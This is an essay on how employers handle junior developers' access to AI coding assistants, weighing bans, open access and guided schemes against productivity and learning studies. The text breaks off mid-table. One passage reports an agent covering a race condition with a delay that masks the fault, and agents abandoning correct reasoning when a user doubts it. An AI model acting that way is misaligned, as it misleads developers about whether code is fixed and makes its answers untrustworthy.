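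The same experiments give reason to doubt that managers should control access, because a manager who distrusts AI users in general may be slow to approve anyone. Smith adds, again without a source, that 58% of new managers get no training for the role. Smith sensibly suggests listing, for each job, the few judgements a person must be able to make unaided, and granting access once they can make them. Software teams can readily do this, for example by giving a junior the merge script and asking what happens when an ID is missing. The assessor should be a senior developer who reads the junior's code, and preferably not the person whose budget pays for the tool.

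In the online discussion, the manager with the three-month ban estimates that seniors spend 30–40% more time with juniors who can't ask an assistant when they get stuck. Since novices tend to gain the most output from AI, a ban also reduces their output more than it would anyone else's. A firm that adopts one has to lengthen juniors' deadlines and give their seniors less other work, or the juniors will fall behind and use the tool in secret. Supporters accept this as part of training, but it is justified only if the juniors become more capable, and none of these employers has measured whether they do.

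Employers that withhold assistants may lose some candidates. According to Yu and Moon, employers increasingly expect new developers to know how to use AI, so a junior who has spent 18 months without an assistant may interview badly for the next job. In a Fortune article on hiring software engineers (2025), one interviewee said that AI "tilts towards those that can adapt quickly" and that new graduates and established professionals alike can be left behind.

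The manager of the juniors on the three-month ban says they compare themselves with friends who ship features faster elsewhere, but also found the rule surprisingly popular with new hires. One had used Copilot from the first day at a previous company and was "secretly terrified" of not knowing how to code without it. Text Blaze advertises its ban as a reason to apply. A short ban with a published end date will probably put off fewer candidates than an open-ended one, especially if the firm can show them what they will learn during it.

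## The case for giving juniors assistants from the first day

Juniors can get open access only because nobody wrote separate rules for them, but there are also reasons to give it to them deliberately. An assistant should help juniors most, because they have the most to look up and ask. Using one is also part of the job they are learning. Supporters of open access therefore think a competence-first policy slows juniors down unnecessarily and leaves them behind their peers at other firms.

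### Training for the job as it now is

Trindade, who writes about managing software teams, makes the most ambitious version of the argument in the blog post *The Kids Are Alright* (2026). Trindade argues that if a senior engineer's job is to lead a project by directing several agents, a junior's job will be to lead a simple project in the same way. Agents would write the code while the junior practised making decisions. For example, the junior would be asked to let customers export their billing history, rather than to add a button that exports a file, and would have to work out what belongs in the export and whether it can handle ten years of data.

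On this view, 18 months of coding by hand prepares a junior for a job that is disappearing. Trindade recalls consulting projects on which a whole team spent its first week setting up its tools, work that an agent can now probably do in ten minutes. That skill is no longer worth much, and Trindade calls experience "the depreciating asset". But Trindade accepts that technical judgement is still a major part of the role, and the post doesn't explain how a junior who directs agents from the first day would acquire it.

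Using the tools well does seem to be a separate skill. For *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed*, Kam, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 21 developers who were expert users of AI what they did with it, and listed 75 tasks with the skills each one needs. One of the four groups of skills was using generative AI effectively. Another was core software engineering, so the study also supports people who want juniors to learn to program. It offers little evidence on which should come first. The researchers, most of them at Google, chose experienced developers who said AI had had a major or transformative effect on their work, so these developers' accounts can't show what happens to someone who learns both skills at once.

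Some juniors may arrive knowing more about the tools than their seniors. In Real Python's *Why Junior Developers Might Know More About AI Than Seniors*, updated in October 2026, Philipp Acsany writes that many developers in stable senior jobs haven't had time to try the tools properly, and their employers have often approved only one. A junior who spent months of job-hunting comparing coding agents can bring knowledge the team lacks, which a ban would waste. Acsany is reporting conversations with developers, so this is an impression. He also notes that an experienced developer, once they start using the tools, is much more likely to spot a generated database change that would lock a busy table.

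The worry about falling behind is partly about appearances. Matera's *AI Policy Is Becoming the New Entry-Level Gatekeeping* describes the choice facing a junior whose employer has no clear rules: "Use AI and risk looking dependent. Avoid AI and risk looking behind." Matera cites a survey by Handshake, a recruitment platform for students and graduates, in which 70% of hiring leaders expected AI to change the requirements for entry-level jobs. Matera also cites GitHub's figure that nearly 80% of new developers on its site used Copilot within their first week, though many of them are presumably students or hobbyists.

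### Questions a junior would rather not ask a colleague

For a new developer who is stuck, asking for help means interrupting someone and admitting what they don't know. A junior can ask an assistant the same basic question five times and nobody will think less of them. Matera's examples of such questions include why an error happens, what changed between two versions of a library, and "Can you explain this code like I am new to the repo?"

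Developers do use AI tools to learn. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which Matera cites, 44% of respondents had used them to learn a coding technique or a language. Kam and colleagues cite an earlier edition in which 61% of professional developers named faster learning as a benefit. Neither figure shows that developers used the tools to avoid embarrassment, or that they learned as much as they thought. The argument about shyness is plausible, but it rests more on common experience than on research.

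It also has a drawback that its supporters tend to leave out. When a junior asks a senior a question, the senior learns what the junior doesn't understand. If the junior working on the delivery bug asks a colleague whether £50 means before or after the voucher, the colleague can answer, and may also realise that nobody has explained the shop's pricing to the junior. If the junior asks an assistant instead, no colleague learns of the gap. Asking privately is probably harmless when the question is about an error message or syntax, but less so when it is about how the business works.

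### The early trials

The claim that novices gain most from AI assistants became popular after *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of customer-support agents. Their employer introduced an assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those who did not have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while experienced and highly skilled agents barely changed. The journal version (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025), which used data from 5,172 agents, put the average gain at 15%. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

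The researchers' explanation matters more for juniors than the percentages. They found suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' practices to everyone else, which helped new agents improve faster. That would make an assistant an easy way to pass on some tacit knowledge. A later field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found shorter chats and more satisfied customers, although customers were no less likely to have to try again. It found signs that the tool disrupted the way top performers worked.

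A support chat is a poor model for software, though. The chat usually ends when the customer leaves, but colleagues have to read, change and repair code for years. A general coding assistant has also learned mostly from code written outside the organisation, so it can pass on good general practice but not what the organisation's best engineers know.

The main early evidence for software comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025). Three companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot before the rest. After exclusions, the sample had 4,867 developers: 1,521 at Microsoft, 316 at Accenture and 3,030 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was only an autocomplete tool.

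Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Of the three companies, only Microsoft showed a statistically significant rise on its own. The 26% applies only to developers who took up the tool, and about 30–40% never tried it.

Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Developers with less than the median tenure raised their output by 27–39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8–13% for the others. Those in junior posts gained 21–40%, compared with 7–16% for those in senior posts. Newer and more junior developers gained more on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The median tenure was somewhere between two and four years, and it counted only time at Microsoft, so a veteran who had just joined was in the short-tenure group. Neither comparison isolates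 developers in their first two years of work.

One early result on real beginners counts against giving them assistants from the first day. Kam and colleagues report that the consultancy McKinsey found developers with less than a year's experience took 7–10% longer on some tasks when they used AI tools. In the same research, developers in general wrote documentation 45–50% faster with AI. McKinsey concluded that the tools were "only as good as the skills of the engineers using them" and recommended extra courses in programming basics for the newest developers.

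The McKinsey result is compatible with the findings of Cui's trials. Someone who has been at Microsoft for two years can usually tell a bad suggestion from a good one, while someone two months into a first job may accept a bad one and spend an hour finding out why the code doesn't work. But both studies used earlier tools. A late-2026 agent runs the tests and corrects many of its own mistakes, so a beginner today may not lose time in the same way. The early studies are therefore better evidence that experience matters than of how much any junior gains today.

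### Pull requests doubled at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on current tools. It studies a mid-sized business-software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that each engineer should merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months. The firm did not cap spending on the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

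The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the rise happened across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused that too.

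Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave one-off gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though both methods probably understate an effect that grows over time. The extra output looks like real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

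This study also has the best 2026 results by seniority. Starting to use AI raised output by 27% among individual contributors, the engineers below senior rank. The gain was 42% for senior engineers, 39% for the staff engineers above them, and 86% for managers, many of whom had previously written little code. The differences between the engineering ranks are not statistically significant, so the fairest reading is that they gained roughly similar proportions. But an individual contributor may have been working for five years, and neither this study nor the other large one from 2026 reports a figure for developers in their first two years.

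*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparing them with people whose AI use they couldn't see. They counted commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

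With agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217%, against 62% for the most active quarter. This is weak support for the claim about novices. The least active quarter had averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, so on those averages the least active gained roughly one commit a week and the most active about thirteen. Also, a developer with few public commits may be a student, a hobbyist or a senior engineer whose main work is private.

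Nothing in the 2026 evidence shows that juniors gain most, and some of it suggests the opposite. A 2026 study in *Science* by Daniotti, Wachs and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Supporters of open access would do better to drop the claim, because they don't need it. If an assistant raises a junior's output by close to 27%, withholding it sacrifices significant output, whether or not senior developers gain more.

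### How much an early start is worth

The argument that juniors need practice with the tools depends on whether practice makes people much better at using them. If it does, a junior under an 18-month ban loses 18 months of improvement, but otherwise the junior can catch up within weeks.

The two large studies have conflicting findings on this. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. These results seem to support starting early, although heavy use may partly be a result of high output, since a developer who ships a lot also accumulates a lot of AI-written code. Time since first use made surprisingly little difference. Developers produced 1.32 times their expected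 output after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine.

Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These users' gains shrank, levelled off, and then jumped when Anthropic released a much better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. If practice were the main cause, the gains should have grown steadily. Developers who took up autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change for months, showed no growth after the initial burst. The researchers conclude that the gains from agents increase more because models improve than because developers learn. In a study by He and colleagues, AI users showed no extra gain after new models came out, but by then so few of the firm's developers were working without AI that the comparison is weak.

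Demirer's early adopters are probably the better test, because practice does not easily explain the pattern over time. If so, a junior who starts a year late gets most of the benefit of the newer model straight away. Knowledge of a particular tool also goes out of date quickly. The firm in He's study began recording its use of Cursor in February 2025 and had replaced it with Claude Code a year later, so a junior who had mastered Cursor had to start again. Trindade's point that experience depreciates applies to prompting as much as to setting up tools.

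This weakens the case against a short ban more than it weakens the case for access in general. A junior who spends three months without an assistant is unlikely to fall permanently behind in tool skill, though it might still hurt them in an interview. An 18-month ban is harder to defend, since the junior would miss generations of tools and the small lessons about when an agent's work needs checking.

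### From more code to working software

More code is useful only if people can use it, and most of the gain disappears before release. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases, the finished versions that users can install, by 20%. For all the tools together, commits rose by 180% but releases by only about 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of them did not.

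The explanation is a bottleneck. At each stage, people have to combine the work that arrives from the stage before with effort of their own, such as fitting changes together and reviewing them. If the incoming work grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the output of that stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how heavily the stage relies on the incoming work, and ρ reflects how easily more of that work can make up for a lack of human effort. The researchers' estimates put ρ at −3, which implies that it can't do so easily. If θ is one half, a figure chosen only for illustration, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because reviewers could not handle any more.

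The formula assumes that nobody moves from writing code to reviewing it, though in practice some people would. The data cover only public projects, not the internal business software many juniors work on. Even so, the pattern matters particularly for juniors, because they work mostly at the start of this chain, where the gains are largest, and depend on seniors for the later stages. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on "technical or institutional knowledge", and first-year juniors have little of either.

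Suppose a junior gets an agent to fix the delivery bug in ten minutes instead of an afternoon, then uses the rest of the afternoon to have it fix five more. The senior now has six changes to review instead of one, so the team has saved its least experienced member time by taking up more of its most experienced member's. If the junior can't answer the senior's questions and passes them on to the agent, the senior also has to do the junior's share of the thinking.

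Something similar happened across the whole firm that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Once a human had started reviewing, pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to merge than others of similar size. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

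Other research points to the same bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites data on more than 10,000 developers. Merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, but the organisations delivered no more than before. *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) warns that if quality falls as volume grows, experienced developers may have to spend more time reviewing and reworking code from less experienced contributors.

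So far, there is no clear sign that quality has fallen. In Cui's trials, reviewers at Microsoft approved a higher share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, although more builds failed at Accenture. At the firm He studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Although these coarse measures miss code that works today but will be hard to change in two years, they are evidence against the idea that open access fills a codebase with obviously bad code.

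Supporters of open access can also fairly say that the review problem isn't specific to juniors. At He's firm, engineers of every rank produced more, and senior engineers increased their output at least as much as those below them. Taking assistants away from juniors would remove only part of the review load and leave seniors with more questions to answer. Hiring or freeing up more reviewers, and deciding which changes need a human reader, would do more to clear the queue than banning juniors from using assistants.

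That answers the objection about output but not the one about learning, because a junior learns little from a review without comments. At He's firm, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the rise in volume, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Newcomers may get even less attention than that. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that maintainers approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little or no ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. A contributor without ownership may be a very experienced developer from elsewhere, and a company can insist on review in a way that volunteers can't. But every new hire starts without ownership of the code, so a junior with open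 access to an assistant could merge twice as many changes as last year's junior and receive no more comments on them.

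## The case for access with required teaching and review

A guided-access policy is meant to get juniors those comments while letting them keep the assistant. Its supporters think that how juniors use an assistant matters more than whether they have one.

Two of the ten juniors in the debugging exercise run by Feng and colleagues used the AI agent very differently. One handed the problem straight to the agent and stopped after seven minutes with two of the three bugs fixed. This junior told the researchers that they normally went on Instagram while an agent was working. The other spent 26 minutes in total, first letting the agent fix all three bugs, then asking how the fixes worked and taking notes. A ban would have stopped both juniors from using the agent, while open access would have left them both to their habits.

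The researchers didn't test what either junior had learned, but other experiments suggest that the difference matters. In the Anthropic trial, developers who asked the assistant for explanations scored far better than those who had it write the code. In a school mathematics experiment, a chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm that an unrestricted one did. If the damage comes from certain ways of using the tool, an employer can prohibit those and let juniors use it in other ways.

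### A senior beside the junior for a year

Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, and Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, proposed the best-known scheme in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* (Russinovich and Hanselman, 2026), an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM. They call it preceptorship, a term from nursing, where an experienced nurse, the preceptor, trains newly qualified nurses on the job.

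According to LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026), Hanselman got the idea from his wife, who trained this way. Russinovich had first thought of an internship. Hanselman wanted juniors on an equal footing with their preceptors so that they would ask questions freely. Juniors might then ask their preceptors some of the questions they now take to an AI assistant.

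A preceptor works with three to five juniors on a real product for at least a year. The preceptor and the junior direct an agent together, then analyse and debug its code. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) explains that the preceptor watches what the junior accepts, rejects and fails to understand. The preceptor also explains the judgements that seniors usually make silently. Between sessions, the preceptor can read the junior's chat logs to decide what to work on next.

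One example in the paper shows what juniors need to be taught. A program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two parts running at the same time gets there first. The agent added a short delay. A delay can stop the crash from appearing in tests without fixing the fault, so a junior might well accept it. When the user challenged the agent, it admitted that its reasoning was wrong. But Russinovich and Hanselman warn that agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user doubts it, so asking "are you sure?" is not a reliable check.

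They also show a user telling the agent to add delays to trigger a race condition, which would make it easier to debug. A junior who watches a senior do this learns how to pin down a fault that comes and goes, which would be hard to learn from a written rule. The examples come from the authors' own projects and date from early 2026 or before, so they don't show how often current agents make such mistakes.

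The main difficulty is the amount of senior developers' time the scheme requires. Russinovich and Hanselman say that traditional teams often have about ten juniors to each lead, so the scheme needs two or three times as many seniors per junior. A firm with 60 juniors would need between 12 and 20 preceptors, and would have to train them first. Russinovich and Hanselman also want an effectively unlimited budget for running the models, which would be hard to secure at a firm that has just capped its token spending. They accept that juniors will reduce a team's capacity at first, and LeadDev adds that investors may be hard to persuade.

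Preceptors also need credit for teaching, because an engineer who teaches loses out if their manager counts only shipped features. The paper doesn't cover how to reward them. According to InfoQ, the two want companies to measure mentoring and pay for it. Hanselman has said that measuring senior engineers' human impact alongside their product impact "is our goal", which suggests that Microsoft doesn't fully do so yet. He again uses hospitals as his model in a Heavybit podcast interview, *Ep. #8, The AI Preceptorship Model with Scott Hanselman*, where he says that hospitals judge preceptors on whether they turn new nurses into senior ones.

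In October 2026, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University announced a version of the scheme called PRAISE (Preceptorship for AI-accelerated Software Engineering). Russinovich and Hanselman introduced it in *What will new developers do when AI writes the code?* (2026), writing that the aim isn't to keep newcomers coding as though AI had never arrived. Microsoft pairs selected early-career engineers with senior preceptors, and participants can take the university's online courses while working full-time. *Microsoft and CMU Team Up To Train Early Career Software Engineers* (Williams, 2026) quotes one participant, Jace Watson, who had made little use of AI tools in his degree and joined to learn how to take full advantage of them.

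It is too early to know whether PRAISE produces better engineers. The paper's evidence on learning is an MIT study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, which is very different from a year of supervised engineering. The paper also claims that AI imposes a "drag" on juniors. That fits poorly with the 27% rise in output among engineers below senior rank at the firm that He and colleagues studied, although the drag may fall on the people who review their code.

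### Explaining the prompts as well as the code

A cheaper measure is to extend the code review that teams already do. Feng and colleagues propose "prompt and code reviews", in which the junior adds a short account of how they worked with the assistant. The account has three parts:

1. The problem, and the result the junior expected.
2. The key prompts that led to the solution, and whether the junior was asking questions or letting the agent edit the code.
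3. A few lines on why the junior chose this approach.

An assistant may draft the first part, but the junior has to write the last part. The junior picks only two or three prompts to keep the account short.

For the delivery bug, the junior might write that an order of exactly £50 should be delivered free but isn't. Key prompts might be why £50 fails when £51 doesn't, and whether any other program uses the same rule. The junior would then explain why they changed the shop's code and left the invoicing program alone. The reviewer can tell from these answers that the junior has found the second copy of the rule but hasn't thought about vouchers, and couldn't have learned either from a one-character change and a passing test.

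The five seniors who reviewed juniors' work in the study had 12 minutes for each junior. In that time, one noticed a junior prompting repeatedly without reading the replies, and called it a "prompting spiral". Another guessed from a junior's question about a single function that the junior felt overwhelmed by the codebase. Three of the five wanted juniors to use ordinary tools such as search, logs and debuggers as well as the AI.

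Not all the seniors liked the idea. One compared it to questioning people about their use of Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, and pointed out that a prompt history doesn't show whether the junior read the output or just kept clicking "accept". Two others preferred to sit with the junior when they could. The study ended with the seniors' comments, so it can't show whether juniors learn from them. The researchers call for tests of that and of the burden on reviewers.

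That burden depends on how often a team reviews prompts. The average developer at He's firm opened about 44 pull requests a month. At 12 minutes each, reviewing the prompts behind all of them would take nearly nine hours a month for each junior. Reviewing one a week would take less than an hour a month, which most teams could probably manage.

Preceptors who read juniors' full chat logs, as Russinovich and Hanselman suggest, get a more accurate picture than they would from excerpts the juniors chose. But juniors lose some privacy, and may stop asking the assistant the basic questions they were too embarrassed to ask a colleague. Feng and colleagues expect some juniors to be uncomfortable showing their false starts. Nine of the 20 engineers in their study didn't know whether their company could already read their prompts. A firm that wants to use the logs for teaching should tell its juniors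 and keep the logs out of performance reviews.

In *Rebuilding the Engineering Growth Ladder for an AI-First World*, a blog post for the consultancy BCG, Paca also recommends reviewing prompts, and adds an exercise that avoids the privacy problem. The junior compares two AI-generated solutions and explains which one they would choose. The senior doesn't need to see the prompts, and the junior has to make a judgement that the senior can question.

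### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Firms can also review juniors' AI-assisted work purely to protect their systems. In March 2026, after outages at Amazon's online shop, the Financial Times reported on the company's internal emails and a briefing. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon's new safeguards would include requiring a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

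Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (*‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg, 2026). It also said that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that the meeting Treadwell wrote about was a regular weekly one. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact, relying on the Financial Times, and omits Amazon's denial.

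The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The email reportedly described a plan, and Amazon may have dropped or narrowed it before replying to Fortune. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon has such a rule, so citing the company as a known example would be wrong.

Other firms may still be tempted by a rule requiring senior approval, which is easy to mistake for guided access. Suppose a junior's agent responds to a race condition by adding a delay. The senior rejects the change, the junior pastes the rejection into the agent, and the senior approves the agent's second attempt, which is a proper fix. The rule has served its purpose by keeping the bad change from reaching customers, but the junior has only passed messages between the senior and the agent.

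A senior developer can sign off a change just by deciding whether the code is safe. Teaching also requires finding out what the junior thought the code was doing and correcting any misunderstanding, which takes longer and doesn't help with this week's release. A sign-off rule may even reduce teaching, because it uses up the same people's time. If the rule covers only changes made with AI, it also gives juniors a reason to hide their use of AI.

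Sign-off may not protect the product if there is too much code to read. One senior in the study by Feng and colleagues warned that the amount of code AI can generate exhausts reviewers, who may then let through code that shouldn't ship. A firm that wants a sign-off rule could make it more useful by having the junior explain the change before the senior decides.

### Learning modes

Learning modes put some of the teaching into the tool. Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced one in 2025. In Claude Code's learning style, the agent explains its choices as it works and leaves some short pieces of code for the user to write. ChatGPT's study mode works towards the answer in steps, asking questions and giving hints. With the delivery bug, Claude Code might write the test and leave the junior to write the comparison, while ChatGPT might ask what the code does with an order of exactly £50.

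Russinovich and Hanselman want AI coding assistants to have a mode for early-career developers. It would coach the junior by default before generating any code, quiz them on the main decisions, and track their strengths and weaknesses, partly for the preceptor's benefit. They compare it to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor for mathematics and science.

Learning modes need no senior time, but they make the junior slower, and a junior can usually switch them off. The mathematics experiment is encouraging about hints, but its pupils were doing set exercises and had no release deadline to meet. In the timed debugging exercise, two juniors who preferred the mode that only answers questions switched to the one that edits the code. An employer could lock the learning mode on, but that would be a nuisance when something urgent breaks. Requiring it for particular tasks, such as a junior's first work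 in an unfamiliar part of the code, would probably work better.

A learning mode can't teach what only colleagues know, either. It can explain a comparison, but not what the shop means by £50 if nobody has written that down. One junior told Feng and colleagues that the reason for a decision is sometimes in somebody's head, where an AI can't find it. Another recalled that an engineer who had been mentoring them finished by telling them to take further questions to ChatGPT. Managers may be tempted to replace mentoring with learning modes in the same way.

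### Some work by hand

The fourth measure is to keep some tasks free of AI while the junior uses it for the rest. According to InfoQ, Russinovich supports this for education and says students need some classes in which using AI counts as cheating. Hanselman, who has been programming for more than 30 years, told Heavybit that using agents for everything is like sending a forklift to the gym, because the weights get lifted but nobody gets stronger. He also described closing three issues with agents without being able to say whether he had really fixed them.

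In practice, a senior would choose a small, non-urgent task that uses a skill the junior will need, such as tracing a fault through unfamiliar code. The junior would do it without an assistant, then go through it with the senior. That discussion matters because the learners in Kapur's research got a lesson after they had struggled. The senior and junior could also give the same task to an agent and compare the results, so that the junior practises reviewing on a problem they already understand.

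One such task a week might take an afternoon, or about a tenth of the junior's working time. That is a lot of time for a job an agent could do in minutes, but much less than 18 months of coding entirely by hand. A junior also has less reason to cheat when the task isn't urgent and the assistant is available for everything else.

Some unaided tasks can be much shorter. The first junior in the debugging exercise used Cursor to draft the written account of what had gone wrong. The researchers then gave the others ten minutes to write theirs without AI, to make sure they had thought about the problem and understood it. A team could ask juniors to do the same after an agent fixes a bug.

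This would also help seniors notice when a junior has fixed something without understanding it. After the exercise, half of the juniors rated their understanding of the codebase at two out of five, though most of them had fixed at least two of the bugs. Half an hour is too short to learn any codebase well, but seniors wouldn't have seen the gap from a pull request with working code.

Research on desirable difficulties supports unaided practice in general, but it doesn't show how much a junior developer needs, or whether one afternoon a week makes up for four and a half days with an agent. A firm would have to find out by checking from time to time what its juniors can do without the agent.

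### Finding the seniors' time

Apart from learning modes, these measures all depend on senior developers, who have less time when everyone produces more code. At He's firm, reviewers' comments didn't keep pace with the extra code. One junior told Feng and colleagues that their seniors were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. Paca cites a survey in which 38% of engineering leaders agreed that AI tools had reduced direct mentoring of juniors by seniors. That is only the leaders' impression, but it fits what happened at He's firm.

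Online commenters quoted by InfoQ doubted that companies would pay for preceptors. One estimated that a junior takes about two years to become productive, while an assistant makes a mid-level developer perhaps 30% more productive today. Another thought that some seniors would refuse to train people who might replace them. But Charity Majors, chief technology officer of the software company Honeycomb, said that senior engineers had pushed for hiring juniors at every company she had seen start doing so in recent years.

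Supporters can reply that AI also frees up some of the time needed for teaching and review. Using AI raised senior engineers' output at He's firm by 42%. A senior with that gain who spent one day in five teaching would still produce about 14% more than before. This calculation favours the supporters, since it counts pull requests as output and ignores the extra code that the senior now has to review. But it suggests that a company could make time for teaching if it accepted a smaller increase in output. A company that tells every engineer to double their pull requests, as He's firm did, has already committed that time to producing more code.

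Juniors are under the same pressure. If the schedule allows ten minutes for the delivery bug because an agent needs only that long, the junior will submit the fix and probably have the assistant write the explanation too. A guided-access policy therefore has to give juniors fewer tasks and set aside particular hours for seniors to teach them. Without those hours, the policy works like open access with more paperwork.

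A firm that can't spare a senior developer as preceptor for every few juniors could start by having each junior discuss one pull request in depth with a senior and fix one small bug by hand each week. This might take a senior an hour or two a week per junior. Withholding the assistant would not save this time, because juniors without one ask seniors more questions and still need someone to teach them when they make mistakes.

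## Whether juniors learn less when they use an assistant

The case for each policy depends partly on how much juniors learn when they use an assistant and whether using it differently would change that.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on this question with working developers. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells a leading coding assistant and so had no commercial reason to want the result.

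### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, through a crowd-work platform and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. All of them wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI assistants. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website.

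After a warm-up exercise without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. They had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

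Nobody could use AI for the quiz. Its 14 questions covered the Trio concepts from the tasks and tested debugging, code reading and understanding of the ideas behind the library. The researchers left out code writing because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The average participant with AI would have ranked about 23rd from the bottom among 100 participants without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such trials.

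Anthropic describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", meaning 17 percentage points. That is a drop of about a quarter from the 67% scored by the group without AI. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, and doesn't explain the mismatch.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes in total on their prompts. The assistant did help people finish, though. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

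The largest gap was on the debugging questions. The median participant hit three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required the concepts that the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by fixing their own errors. That is plausible and fits the research on desirable difficulties, but the trial didn't vary how many errors people met, and the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for anyone who expects juniors to move straight to reviewing AI-written code, since most of a reviewer's work is finding faults.

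In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change platforms and record people's screens before they could trust the comparison. Strangers working alone for a fee may cheat more readily than employees, but telling juniors not to use assistants may not be enough to stop them.

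### How junior the "mostly junior" developers were

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but the paper's table shows that 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, 19 for four to six years, and only four for one to three years. Shen and Tamkin later corrected typing errors in this table, but these totals match both the counts and the percentages in the first version.

Years of coding can include years before a first job. Someone who began programming at 15 and graduated at 22 has seven years' experience on this measure and may be in a first job. Most participants were between 25 and 35, so some were probably junior developers, meaning they had less than two years' paid work, but the paper doesn't say how many.

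The trial is therefore better evidence about developers learning something new than about juniors specifically. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, although the least experienced band had only two people in each group. An employer who accepts the result has some reason to worry about a developer with ten years' experience learning a new system with an assistant. But juniors have much more to learn, and nearly every task they do involves something new to them, as the Trio task did for its participants.

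### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
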